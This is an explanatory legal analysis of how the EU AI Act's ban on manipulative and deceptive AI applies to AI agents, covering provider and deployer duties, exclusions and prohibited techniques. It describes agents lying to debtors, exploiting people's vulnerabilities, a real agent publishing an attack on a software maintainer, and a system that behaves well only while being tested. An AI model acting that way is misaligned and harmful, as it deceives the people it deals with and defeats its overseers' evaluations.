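# The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI and its application to AI agents

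## What the ban says, and what counts as an AI agent

The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Most systems carry no special duties. The Act requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, sets many more requirements for high-risk systems (such as software that marks exams or sifts job applications), and bans a few practices outright. Article 5 lists the banned practices. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), is harmful manipulation and deception, which has been banned since 2 February 2025.

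An AI agent is an AI system that plans, uses outside tools and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Companies can use agents to answer customers, chase unpaid bills or sell subscriptions, and much of that work involves getting people to do things. The Act does not ban ordinary persuasion. It also has no separate category for agents, so whether the ban applies to an agent depends on wording written for AI systems in general.

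### The four conditions

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, meaning ones that escape conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique's aim or effect is to materially distort how a person or group behaves. This means that the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person who took it, someone else or a group.

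The EU's executive has explained how it reads this text in guidelines on prohibited practices, which form the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2025). They contain four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a prohibited technique, that is, a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
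3. The technique aims at, or results in, a material distortion of how a person or a group behaves.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link has to run from the technique, through the distortion, to the harm.

All four conditions have to hold at once. Suppose an agent lies to a customer about a delivery date, and the customer wastes an afternoon waiting at home. The lie is a deceptive technique and may well have changed what the customer did, but a lost afternoon is not significant harm, so the ban does not apply. The ban also does not apply to an agent that talks someone into a ruinous purchase openly and with accurate information, because it uses none of the techniques the ban covers. The European Commission also wants authorities to read the Article 5 prohibitions narrowly, partly because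 breaches carry the Act's highest fines, and this counts against finding a breach in doubtful cases.

Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* contrasts this with the Act's treatment of high-risk AI, where the law classifies the systems themselves. The same agent can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how each company uses it.

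Article 5(1)(b) is easy to confuse with the ban. It concerns AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the ban, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a prohibited technique. *Prohibited practices*, a web page of Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete risky challenges. The toy need not deceive anyone to be covered. Another of the page's examples, AI systems that aim deceptive offers and scams at older people, would probably fall under both provisions. The page mistakenly repeats the ban's conditions, including the prohibited technique, under Article 5(1)(b).

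### How the wording widened

In April 2021 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a much narrower ban that covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's overview, had set out that version's wording in the spring. The final text followed in 2024.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
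|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As in 2023 |
| Link to the distortion | Purpose | Objective or effect | As in 2023 |
| Whose behaviour | A person's | A person's or a group's | As in 2023 |
| Test for the distortion | "Materially", with no further test | Impaired ability to make an informed decision, and a different decision as a result | As in 2023 |
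| Harm | Physical or psychological; actual or likely | Significant; actual or likely | Significant; actual or reasonably likely |

According to another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series, Parliament's amendments added manipulation and deception to the subliminal techniques the ban originally covered. Without this change, the ban would hardly matter for agents. An agent influences people mostly through words they can read or hear, and a false claim in a chat window is not subliminal, however much damage it does.

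The second change concerns proof. Under the 2021 draft the system had to use its technique "in order to" distort behaviour, so an authority would have had to show a purpose. With "effect" beside "objective", it is enough that the distortion happened. This matters for agents because they can pick up manipulative habits in training that nobody planned. Parliament put the word "purposefully" in front of "manipulative" at the same time, though, and the two choices sit awkwardly together. (The Commission's answer, in brief, is that no human has to intend the manipulation.)

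Adding groups to the wording extended the ban to systems that sway many people at once. The new test for distortion gave authorities something more definite to look for than the word "materially" alone. It closely follows the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, which the European Commission accepts as a source of inspiration for interpreting the ban.

Replacing "physical or psychological" harm with "significant" harm both widened and narrowed the ban. The earlier wording left out financial harm, so a system that tricked people out of their savings would not have been covered unless the loss also made them ill. The new wording covers financial harm but excludes small harms of every kind. In the final text, the negotiators kept nearly all of Parliament's wording but changed "likely" to "reasonably likely", which presumably gives a company some room to argue that a harm was too remote.

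Article 5 changed again in 2026, when the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a prohibition on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition takes effect in December 2026 and is the ninth practice listed in *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview. The recitals that explain the amendment (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law) cover only this kind of material, not manipulation.

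Where a provider did not intend its system to produce such images, the new rule applies only if that outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Article 5(1)(a) does not mention safeguards, so any credit a provider gets for taking precautions against manipulation comes from the guidelines.

### The standing of the guidelines

The ban is a single sentence, and the Act does not define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, so companies and authorities lean heavily on the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of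 the European Union, the EU's highest court.

The document from that day was technically a draft. Its cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), records approval of the content, and heise online's *AI Act in practice*, a German news report, explained that formal adoption would follow once the text had been translated into all official EU languages. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an entry on an Italian legal website, dates the adoption to July 2025, and according to the Bundesnetzagentur all the language versions have been available since 29 July. On that date the Commission also issued a companion text, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in which it noted that it was adopting the two in parallel.

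The Commission has promised to review the guidelines regularly in light of experience and new technology. Its current overview of the Act still refers to the version published in February 2025.

A company can use the guidelines to predict fairly well how an authority will approach a case. The Bundesnetzagentur, for example, bases its own account of the prohibitions on them. But the Commission describes its examples as only indicative and insists on a case-by-case assessment. The Court could also read the ban more widely or more narrowly than the Commission does. Following the guidelines is sensible, but a company that does so could still be found in breach of the ban.

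### Systems, models, providers and deployers

The ban applies to an "AI system", which Article 3 of the Act defines along with the other terms that matter here. According to the text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is machine-based, is designed to run with some autonomy, and may adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input what output to produce. That output might be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content, and it can affect either the physical world or a virtual environment.

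Autonomy and adaptiveness exclude very little. According to the European Commission, a system has enough autonomy if it can generate an output that no human controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a human has to type in each input. Adaptiveness is optional, because the definition uses the word "may". Inference is the main element that separates AI systems from other software, and it excludes programs that only execute rules written entirely by people. Software that learned from data how to reach its goal usually counts as an AI system, as does software that reasons from encoded knowledge, although the Commission excludes some simple statistical and optimisation methods.

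The objectives mentioned in the definition can be implicit, meaning that nobody stated them but they can be deduced from the system's behaviour. Implicit objectives may arise from the training data or from contact with the environment. They can differ from the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider had in mind and described in its instructions and sales material. For example, the definition still covers a system that the provider meant to give customers advice but that learned in training to get them to say yes.

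A "provider" is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. It doesn't matter whether anyone pays for the system. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its authority. The European Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used in practice. People who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity are not deployers. One company can be both, for example when it builds a system and then runs it itself.

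A "general-purpose AI model", such as a large language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The model is a component, and adding an interface through which people or other software can use it makes the result an AI system. The ban names only systems, but it covers both general-purpose and single-purpose ones.

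### What makes a system an agent

The Act has no category of "agent", and the industry uses the term loosely. As a working definition, an agent differs from a chatbot that only answers questions in that it plans, uses tools, takes steps unattended, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts to results. Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to recover overdue payments. The agent works out which customers to contact and in what order. It looks up their accounts and sends emails through the shop's mail system, continuing for days without anyone approving the messages. When a customer agrees to pay in instalments, it enters the new schedule in the shop's books, which changes the customer's obligations. When a friendly reminder gets no answer, it sends a sterner one.

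Such an agent clearly meets the Act's definition of an AI system. It runs on machines and has an objective, which is to collect the money. Its planning counts as inference because it works out what to do next from the accounts it has read, rather than following a sequence written by a programmer. It carries out steps unattended, which is far more autonomy than the definition requires. Its outputs include content (the emails) and decisions (whom to press for payment), and through its tools it influences both the shop's books and the customer.

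Only the fifth feature, adaptiveness, needs care. In the Act, it means self-learning, through which a system may come to respond differently to the same input. An agent that adopts a stern tone after a customer has been silent for a week is responding to new input, so that change alone doesn't make it adaptive. If it also records which tone worked and uses that record with the next customer, it begins to look adaptive in the Act's sense. The agent is an AI system either way, because the definition doesn't require adaptiveness.

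A product's name does not determine whether it counts as an AI agent. A program that follows rules written by a person to send three fixed reminders, after 7, 14 and 30 days, is not an AI system, even if its seller advertises it as an "agent". A product that nobody calls an agent may still have all five features.

The Commission reached the same conclusion about agents in 2026, having issued no guidance on them by the start of that year. In May, the law firm ECIJA's note *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) ("brokers" here means agents, and "RIA" the AI Act) reported that the Commission had updated its official FAQ to cover them. In its answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.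 The existing definitions are therefore sufficient, and the rules on systems and models apply to agents too. Among the rules on systems, the Commission singles out Article 5(1)(a) and (b) as particularly relevant and adds that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design and development.

That answer comes from an FAQ, not from guidelines, and the Commission calls its views on the subject "only preliminary". It is monitoring how agents develop and will consider further strategies for their risks if needed. Accounts conflict on whether its 2026 guidance on the disclosure duties in Article 50 covers agents. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the guidance names agents as examples, but Nair (2026), in *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks*, found no mention of them in any of the three documents. Neither account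 concerns the ban. Guidelines that the Commission has planned on other subjects may be more useful for agents. They appear in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission text, and one set will cover how responsibilities are divided along the AI value chain, from the maker of a model to the company that deploys an agent.

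## Deciding whether the ban covers the agent, and who answers for it

An AI agent is an AI system, so the ban's first condition depends on whether someone has placed the agent on the EU market, put it into service or used it. The assessor has to work out who did which of these things. The ban may still not apply if the activity is excluded or the case falls beyond the limits of the Act's reach outside the EU.

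### Placing on the market, putting into service and using

"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) repeat the Act's definition of making available, which is supplying the system for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. A company can place an agent on the market by any route, including selling a download, letting customers log in to a cloud service, or opening an API (an interface through which other software can call the agent).

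"Putting into service" means supplying a system in the EU for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the supplier's own use. This covers a company that builds an agent in-house and never sells it. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission reads it broadly to include running the system at any time after its release, building it into a larger service or process, and misusing it, even in ways the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Article 5 applies to all AI systems, including those already on the market when the ban began to apply.

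If the furniture shop rents a finished agent from a software company to recover overdue payments, the software company is the provider, because it placed the agent on the market, and the shop is the deployer. Employees who run the agent under the shop's procedures are not deployers themselves. The shop remains a deployer if it hires a contractor to operate the agent on its behalf.

Now suppose the shop's own programmers take a language model from an AI company, write the software that lets it plan and act, and connect it to the customer accounts and the mail system. The shop has developed an AI system and put it into service for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer. The AI company provides only the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for agent providers, describes the model and the agent as two separate regulated objects. The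 Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models governs the model, and its rules on AI systems govern the agent.

A company's role is harder to classify when it adds tools to an agent. Say the shop rents an agent that only drafts reminders, then gives it the power to send them and to change payment plans. The shop is certainly a deployer, because "use" includes integrating a system into one's own processes, but it is less clear whether it has also become a provider. Article 25 of the Act sets out when a company that rebrands or alters someone else's system takes over the provider's role, but it applies only where the result is a high-risk system, and an agent that sends payment reminders probably isn't one. The question is then whether the shop "developed" a system under the Act's general definition of a provider. Writing software that makes a drafting aid act unattended looks much more like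 development than connecting a mailbox through a settings page, which looks like configuration.

| Arrangement | What the shop does | The shop's role | Who else may answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a finished agent | Uses it | Deployer | The agent's maker, as provider |
| Builds an agent on another firm's model | Puts it into service and uses it | Provider and deployer | The model's maker, under the separate rules for models |
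| Adds tools to a rented agent | Uses it, and may put a new system into service | Deployer, perhaps also provider | The original maker, as provider of the agent it supplied |

The shop that added tools can be held responsible under the ban for what the agent does to customers, whether the shop counts as a provider or a deployer. Article 5(1)(a) forbids use as well as supply, and the same maximum fine applies to providers and deployers. The classification mainly affects which precautions an authority will expect from the shop.

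### How the guidelines divide the duties

As a general principle, the Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system. Deployers must not use any AI system in a way that Article 5 prohibits, and must not bypass the provider's built-in safety features. Providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. The Commission bases the provider's duty on the wording of Article 5, which prohibits placing such a system on the market or putting it into service, as well as using it.

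The word "behave" matters for agents because it extends the duty to systems that are likely to manipulate people unasked. A provider therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that no customer asked for manipulation. But the Commission expects safeguards only against reasonably foreseeable behaviour and misuse, and only as far as the measures are feasible and proportionate.

In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited uses in their terms, but such a term does not protect a deployer who ignores it. In the Commission's example, an employer who uses an AI system to infer its workers' emotions is subject to the prohibition even if the provider's terms rule out that use.

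The term probably won't be enough for the provider of an agent either. The Commission expects a general-purpose chatbot that may manipulate people to have safe design and technical safeguards before release. It accepts that some providers will have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions of use, because they can't know what their customers are doing, but it has in mind prohibitions tied to a very specific purpose, such as inferring emotions at work, and its list leaves out manipulation. The difference makes sense because a provider may not know whether a customer is using an emotion detector on employees, but it can test whether pressure to meet a target makes its agent lie to people.

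Providers and deployers must also keep a system compliant throughout its life, so an agent that complied in January may cause a breach in March after its provider has swapped in a new model. A provider that learns of prohibited misuse by a particular customer must respond, and it is more likely to learn of misuse if the agent runs on a platform the provider controls, as many commercial agents do. The Commission adds that this duty should not lead to general monitoring of deployers' activities.

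Suppose the shop's rented agent invents a court date to frighten a customer into paying. If the shop told it to do so, the shop has used the agent in a prohibited way, provided the ban's other conditions are met. The agent's maker is also responsible only if such use was reasonably likely and the maker did too little to prevent it. If the shop asked only for the best possible recovery rate and the agent came up with the lie on its own, the focus shifts to the maker and to what its tests showed, or would have shown if it had run them.

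That doesn't clear the shop, because under Article 5(1)(a) it is enough that a technique has the effect of distorting behaviour. This rule is stricter than the one for the newest prohibitions. The AI Omnibus, or the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans the use of AI systems to make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material only where the deployer uses the system for that purpose, and its recitals exclude accidental generation. The new paragraph applies by its terms only to those two prohibitions, which makes it harder for the shop to argue that a deployer who never wanted any manipulation deserves the same treatment. Lawmakers amended Article 5 in 2026 without adding such protection to the manipulation ban. The shop has a better argument under the guidelines, which call for each company's responsibilities to be interpreted proportionately.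 A deployer that supervised its agent sensibly and had no way of foreseeing the lie could make this argument, though nothing in the Act guarantees that it will succeed.

### Agents assembled from several firms' parts

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how laws and policies define agentic AI, argues that the division between providers and deployers "collapses" once companies build agents from several parts. In its example, a deployer takes an open-weight language model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), wraps it in software that makes it act in a loop, and connects it to a live database. This fundamentally changes what the system can do, and Osmond and Jego think the Act provides no clear way to assign liability for what the combined system does. They add that the original developer cannot foresee an agent's steps, because the agent finds its own path to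 a goal.

The strongest reply is that the example assigns the second company the wrong role. The company downloaded a model, then built the first AI system in the chain and put it into service. That makes it the system's provider and, once it runs the system, its deployer too. This is the ordinary result of the distinction Nannini and colleagues draw between the model and the agent. One company holds both roles, and the Act does identify who answers for the agent.

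The point about foreseeability is also weaker than it seems. A company that rewards a collection agent for money collected can foresee that the agent may start to exaggerate the consequences of not paying, even though nobody can predict the exact emails it will write. Under the guidelines, foreseeability depends on the agent's likely behaviour rather than its exact steps.

Longer chains work the same way. If one company sells an agent platform, a second sells a customised version under its own name, and a third uses that version on customers, the first two can each be the provider of the system they supplied, and the third is a deployer. The ban covers a company that supplies a tool, such as an address database, only if the tool is itself an AI system that meets the ban's conditions.

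The reply does not solve the problem of knowledge. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) accept the Act's three roles of model provider, system provider and deployer, but argue that agents widen the information gaps between them. The model's maker usually has the most technical expertise, while companies further down the supply chain know the setting in which the agent works. Some risks appear only when a particular model is combined with particular tools, and the model's maker can't fully anticipate them. When something goes wrong, the cause may lie in how the parts interact, and the evidence is spread across several companies. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem".

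The Act's most demanding rules on sharing information between companies concern high-risk systems. Under Article 25, as amended by the AI Omnibus, a company whose system someone else turns into a high-risk one must give the new provider technical documentation, warn it about known limitations and failures, and grant it access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the company clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. A company building an ordinary sales or debt-collection agent is entitled to less information. Article 53 requires the makers of general-purpose AI models, apart from some open-source ones, to give companies that build on a model information about its capabilities and limitations. The company has to negotiate for anything more, such as access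 for testing or information from its other suppliers.

Under the ban, each provider's duty depends on what it could reasonably foresee, so every provider in a chain might truthfully show that its own part looked harmless. The deployer would then be left to answer for the result, because the agent's effect alone is enough to make it responsible, even though it may well understand the technology least. This is a weakness in how the roles are divided, though I don't think it makes the division fail. A company that rents an agent therefore has good reason to ask, before signing, what the provider tested.

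The ban does not cover the makers of bare models, but makers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act classes these as models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission notes in its FAQ on agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that classification. Providers of such models can follow a voluntary code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

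### Private users, researchers and open-source developers

The exclusion in Article 2 of the Act that matters most for agents covers people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission treats "personal" and "non-professional" as separate requirements. An activity is professional if someone regularly earns money from it, so a landlord whose agent writes to tenants about the rent is probably a deployer, while a tenant who uses an agent to reply is not.

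Criminal activity never counts as purely personal, even if the offender gains nothing by it. Without this rule, a private fraudster who used an agent to target strangers could have claimed the exclusion for personal activity. The Commission limits the rule to criminal law, so someone who breaks only consumer or data protection rules can still rely on the exclusion, although those laws continue to apply.

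The exclusion protects only the user. The company that supplied the agent keeps all its duties as a provider, even if every one of its customers is a private person.

The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The other covers systems specifically developed and put into service for scientific research alone. A laboratory may therefore build a deceptive agent to study how people respond to it, and a company may try out manipulative sales techniques on simulated customers. Once the company tries those techniques on real customers, the development exclusion no longer applies, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act has separate rules for such tests, under which participants must give free and informed consent.

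Open-source developers have an exclusion too, but it does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, so publishing an agent as open source does not exempt its developer from the ban. A hobbyist who publishes code non-commercially might still argue that they never "placed it on the market", since the definition requires a commercial activity. That argument would apply equally to closed software.

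### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

An incident from February 2026 poses some difficulty for these exclusions. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him for "prejudice" and linked to it in the discussion. The programmer Willison (2026) described the exchange on 12 February. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, also lists the incident, along with an account from The Register. According to that account, Shambaugh had cited a rule that contributions must come from people.

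In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used public activity data to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reported on the blog that this person called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent did. The agent's personality file included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an agent.

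Suppose the operator had lived in the EU. Running the agent was plainly "use". The operator seems to have earned nothing from it, so the exclusion for personal activity might apply, and the outcome may depend on which of Shambaugh's explanations is right. If the operator directed the attack, and national law treats it as criminal harassment or defamation, the exclusion does not apply. If the agent acted alone, the operator may well have committed no crime, since many offences require intent, and the exclusion could apply. This gives owners a strange incentive to supervise their agents less, because doing so strengthens their claim to be outside the ban.

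An authority could resist this result in two ways. It could argue that a campaign among strangers on a public website isn't "purely personal". The guidelines don't settle the point, and their example of personal use is a facial recognition system guarding someone's own front door. The authority could also argue that the operator is a provider, because they assembled a new system and put it into service. The exclusion covers only the duties of deployers. The second argument seems weaker, because writing a personality file and choosing between models looks more like configuring OpenClaw than developing a new system.

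Calling the project an experiment would not help the operator, because the agent was dealing with real people and OpenClaw was not built solely for science. OpenClaw's developers could not rely on its open-source licence, and an authority would have to ask whether their program was reasonably likely to behave in a way the ban prohibits. Before any of this, the authority would have to find the operator. The incident helps explain why Shambaugh called for rules that make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners.

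### Agents run from outside the EU

Under Article 2(1), as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* page, the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever those providers are based. It also applies to deployers established or located in the EU, and to providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

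An investment firm in Dubai might rent an agent from an American software company. The agent might then find a retired teacher in Porto on a social network and write to her, unprompted, about a fund.

The rule on sales into the EU does not apply to the Dubai firm, because the firm does not supply an AI system to anyone. It applies to the American company if that company also offers the agent to customers in the EU, for instance through an API. The rule on deployers in the EU would apply to the Dubai firm if it ran the agent from an office in Lisbon, but not if it has no presence in the EU.

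Whether the Act applies then depends on where the agent's output is used, since it must be "used in the Union". On a narrow reading, the firm uses the message in Dubai and the teacher only receives it. The example in the European Commission's *Recital 22* page fits this reading, since a company in the EU hires a foreign contractor and gets back the results of the contractor's AI system. On a wider reading, a persuasive message is used where it persuades people, in this case Porto. The same recital supports this reading, since its stated aims are to prevent companies from circumventing the Act and to protect people located in the EU. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, goes further still, stating in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act applies if a system's use "has an impact on people in the EU".

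The wider reading seems better. Otherwise a company could escape a ban meant to protect people in the EU by moving its agent outside the EU and writing to the same people from there.

The recital covers output "intended to be used in the Union", whereas the article requires only that the output be "used" there. Suppose the Dubai firm told its agent to find investors without mentioning Europe, and the agent picked the teacher. The firm could argue that it never intended the output to be used in the EU. But a recital helps to interpret an article and cannot override it, and the article does not mention intention. The firm's argument is also less convincing because it set no geographical limit and let the agent choose whom to approach. If the article's plain wording is enough, a court need not decide what the firm intended. Making a firm in Dubai pay a fine is a separate difficulty.

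### Personal agents on the EU market

These questions have become more pressing now that large companies sell agents to the public. OpenAI's Dots are assistants that work continuously on their own cloud computers and often offer help before the user asks. They can connect to more than 4,000 applications, according to *OpenAI lanza sus 'dots' en Europa* (El Español, 2026). *OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026) reports, based on the company's announcement, that OpenAI extended them to the European Economic Area, which includes the whole EU, on 2 December 2026. Purchases through ChatGPT's wallet are still limited to users in the United States.

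Dots had reached the EU market earlier. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that at the launch on 29 September, OpenAI excluded European subscribers to its Pro plan but gave Business Premium accounts access everywhere. Placing on the market means the first supply, and supply to businesses counts, so OpenAI's duties as a provider under the ban date from 29 September.

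Meta's rival agent, Muse, was not yet available to European consumers on 3 December, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The rule on sales into the EU therefore doesn't cover the consumer version of Muse, but the Act may still apply to Meta. If a Muse user in Ohio has the agent haggle with a private seller in Berlin, the user is probably exempt as a private person. But the messages arrive in the EU, so on the wider reading of "used in the Union", Meta is responsible for them as the provider.

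## Deciding whether the agent used a prohibited technique

The ban's second condition is that the agent used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's guidelines give examples of each and describe the lawful persuasion that the ban doesn't cover. The word "purposefully" is the hardest to apply, because it seems to require that someone intended the manipulation.

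### Subliminal techniques

The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include text flashed too briefly for anyone to notice, words masked by other sounds, and images hidden inside other images. Another is a game with a headset that reads brain activity, in which the AI secretly trains players' brains to reveal information such as bank details. Two of the examples need no special equipment. "Misdirection" means drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. "Temporal manipulation" means altering users' sense of time, which can make them impatient or dependent.

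An agent that only writes text can't flash an image, but it can misdirect the reader's attention. For example, it might fill a message with news of a discount so that the reader misses the cancellation fee. Because a reader who looks again will find the fee, an authority would probably do better to treat the message as manipulative or misleading rather than subliminal. Agents that speak, appear as a face on a screen or build web pages have more ways to use subliminal techniques.

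The technique also has to be capable of influencing behaviour, and the evidence that subliminal techniques can do so is weak. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2023) reviews the psychological research to clarify the terms of Article 5. In the most famous experiment, in 1957, Vicary flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" for 1/3000 of a second every five seconds during films seen by 45,699 people. Sales reportedly rose by 18.1% for Coca-Cola and 57.7% for popcorn, but other researchers have often challenged the result. Later studies of subliminal influence have produced conflicting results. Zhong and colleagues found no concrete evidence that AI had manipulated anyone subliminally, although they thought it could make the techniques more effective by tailoring the timing and content to each person. Few cases about agents are likely to depend on the ban on subliminal techniques.

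### Manipulative techniques

The European Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed to, or "objectively" aims to, influence or control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. Such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. For example, a system might play background sounds or show images that make users anxious, or use someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them.

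The prohibited techniques include ones that people are aware of but can't control or resist, according to the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which reproduces the Act's own explanation of the ban. A debt-collection agent that messages an anxious customer all night may therefore be manipulating them even though the customer knows what it is doing.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish deception, which supplies false information, from manipulation, which interferes with how people weigh information that may be true. They illustrate this interference with five well-studied mental habits, including our tendency to leave things as they are. Uber's software used that tendency when drivers tried to log off, by telling them about high demand nearby. It also lined up the next ride before the current one had ended, so drivers didn't have to decide to continue.

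Agents are well suited to this kind of influence because they remember past exchanges, choose when to write and adjust to results. An agent might find that a customer gives in more easily late at night and hold back its offers until then, and those offers could be entirely accurate.

### Deceptive techniques

A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do, in a way that undermines their free choice. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. Its other example is a system that learns to recognise when someone is testing it, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it after the test. That system deceives its testers, so the distorted decision would presumably be their approval of it.

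Telling people that they are dealing with an AI reduces the risk of deception, and the Act separately requires it. But this disclosure doesn't excuse lies about other things. A customer who knows that software wrote an email may still believe the false court date in it. The Commission accepts that the ban can cover a chatbot even if it has told people that it is a chatbot.

It also warns about combinations of techniques. Emotional pressure can make people less likely to question a false claim, and the false claim then adds to the pressure. Agents can spread these combinations over weeks. A debt-collection agent might ask sympathetically about a customer's health on Monday, mention the customer's children on Wednesday and invent a deadline on Friday. The first two messages look kind on their own, so an assessor needs to read the whole exchange.

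### Where lawful persuasion ends

Lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason. The European Commission distinguishes it from manipulation mainly by how open and accurate it is, whether the person consents and whose interests it serves. These factors don't carry equal weight, and some are harder to judge when an agent is involved.

To be open, the persuader has to explain the system's objectives and how it works. A collection agent can do this fairly easily by stating that it is an AI working for the shop and that its aim is to get the customer to pay. A personal assistant has more to explain, such as any commission its maker receives from a hotel chain. A user who doesn't know about the commission will mistake a sales pitch for neutral advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes chatbots' manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation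 as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. The legal concept is wider, because people can also fall victim to pressure whose purpose is obvious.

An agent has to give accurate information to avoid misleading people, but accuracy isn't enough. The Commission notes, drawing on EU consumer protection case law, that correct information can still mislead through its presentation. For example, an agent might truthfully list nine advantages of a loan and mention the interest rate in a footnote. Whether this misleads anyone depends on how easily an ordinary reader would find and understand the rate.

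Consent can make some unusual techniques acceptable. The Commission would allow a language-learning system to use subliminal techniques on people who freely agreed to them after a clear explanation, and the Act protects lawful medical treatment, for example where patients have given explicit consent. People have to know what they are agreeing to, so ticking a box to accept "personalised communication" would not cover an agent that times its offers to a user's low moods. Ordinary persuasion doesn't need consent, so an agent may send an honest payment reminder to a customer who never agreed to receive one.

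Of the four questions, whose interest the influence serves is the least useful on its own. The Commission says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. But every sales agent serves the seller, and a shop that honestly persuades someone to buy an overpriced sofa has not manipulated them. In the Commission's examples, one company analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, while another does so secretly to offer products at higher prices when customers are most likely to buy. The two companies differ at least as clearly in secrecy as in whose interest they serve.

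Compliance with other laws also counts in a company's favour. According to the European Commission's text of the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. This does not protect an advertising agent that invents customer reviews.

### Whether anyone has to intend the manipulation

Nobody has to intend the distortion, because an "effect" is enough. Under the recital, neither the provider nor the deployer needs to intend significant harm either. The law is less clear about whether the technique itself must be intended, because it uses the word "purposefully".

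The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban on manipulative techniques to systems "that manipulate individuals without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn to manipulate because its training data contained many examples of manipulation or because manipulation earned it better feedback. The Commission applies the same reasoning to deception, which a system may learn because deception improves its performance on a task.

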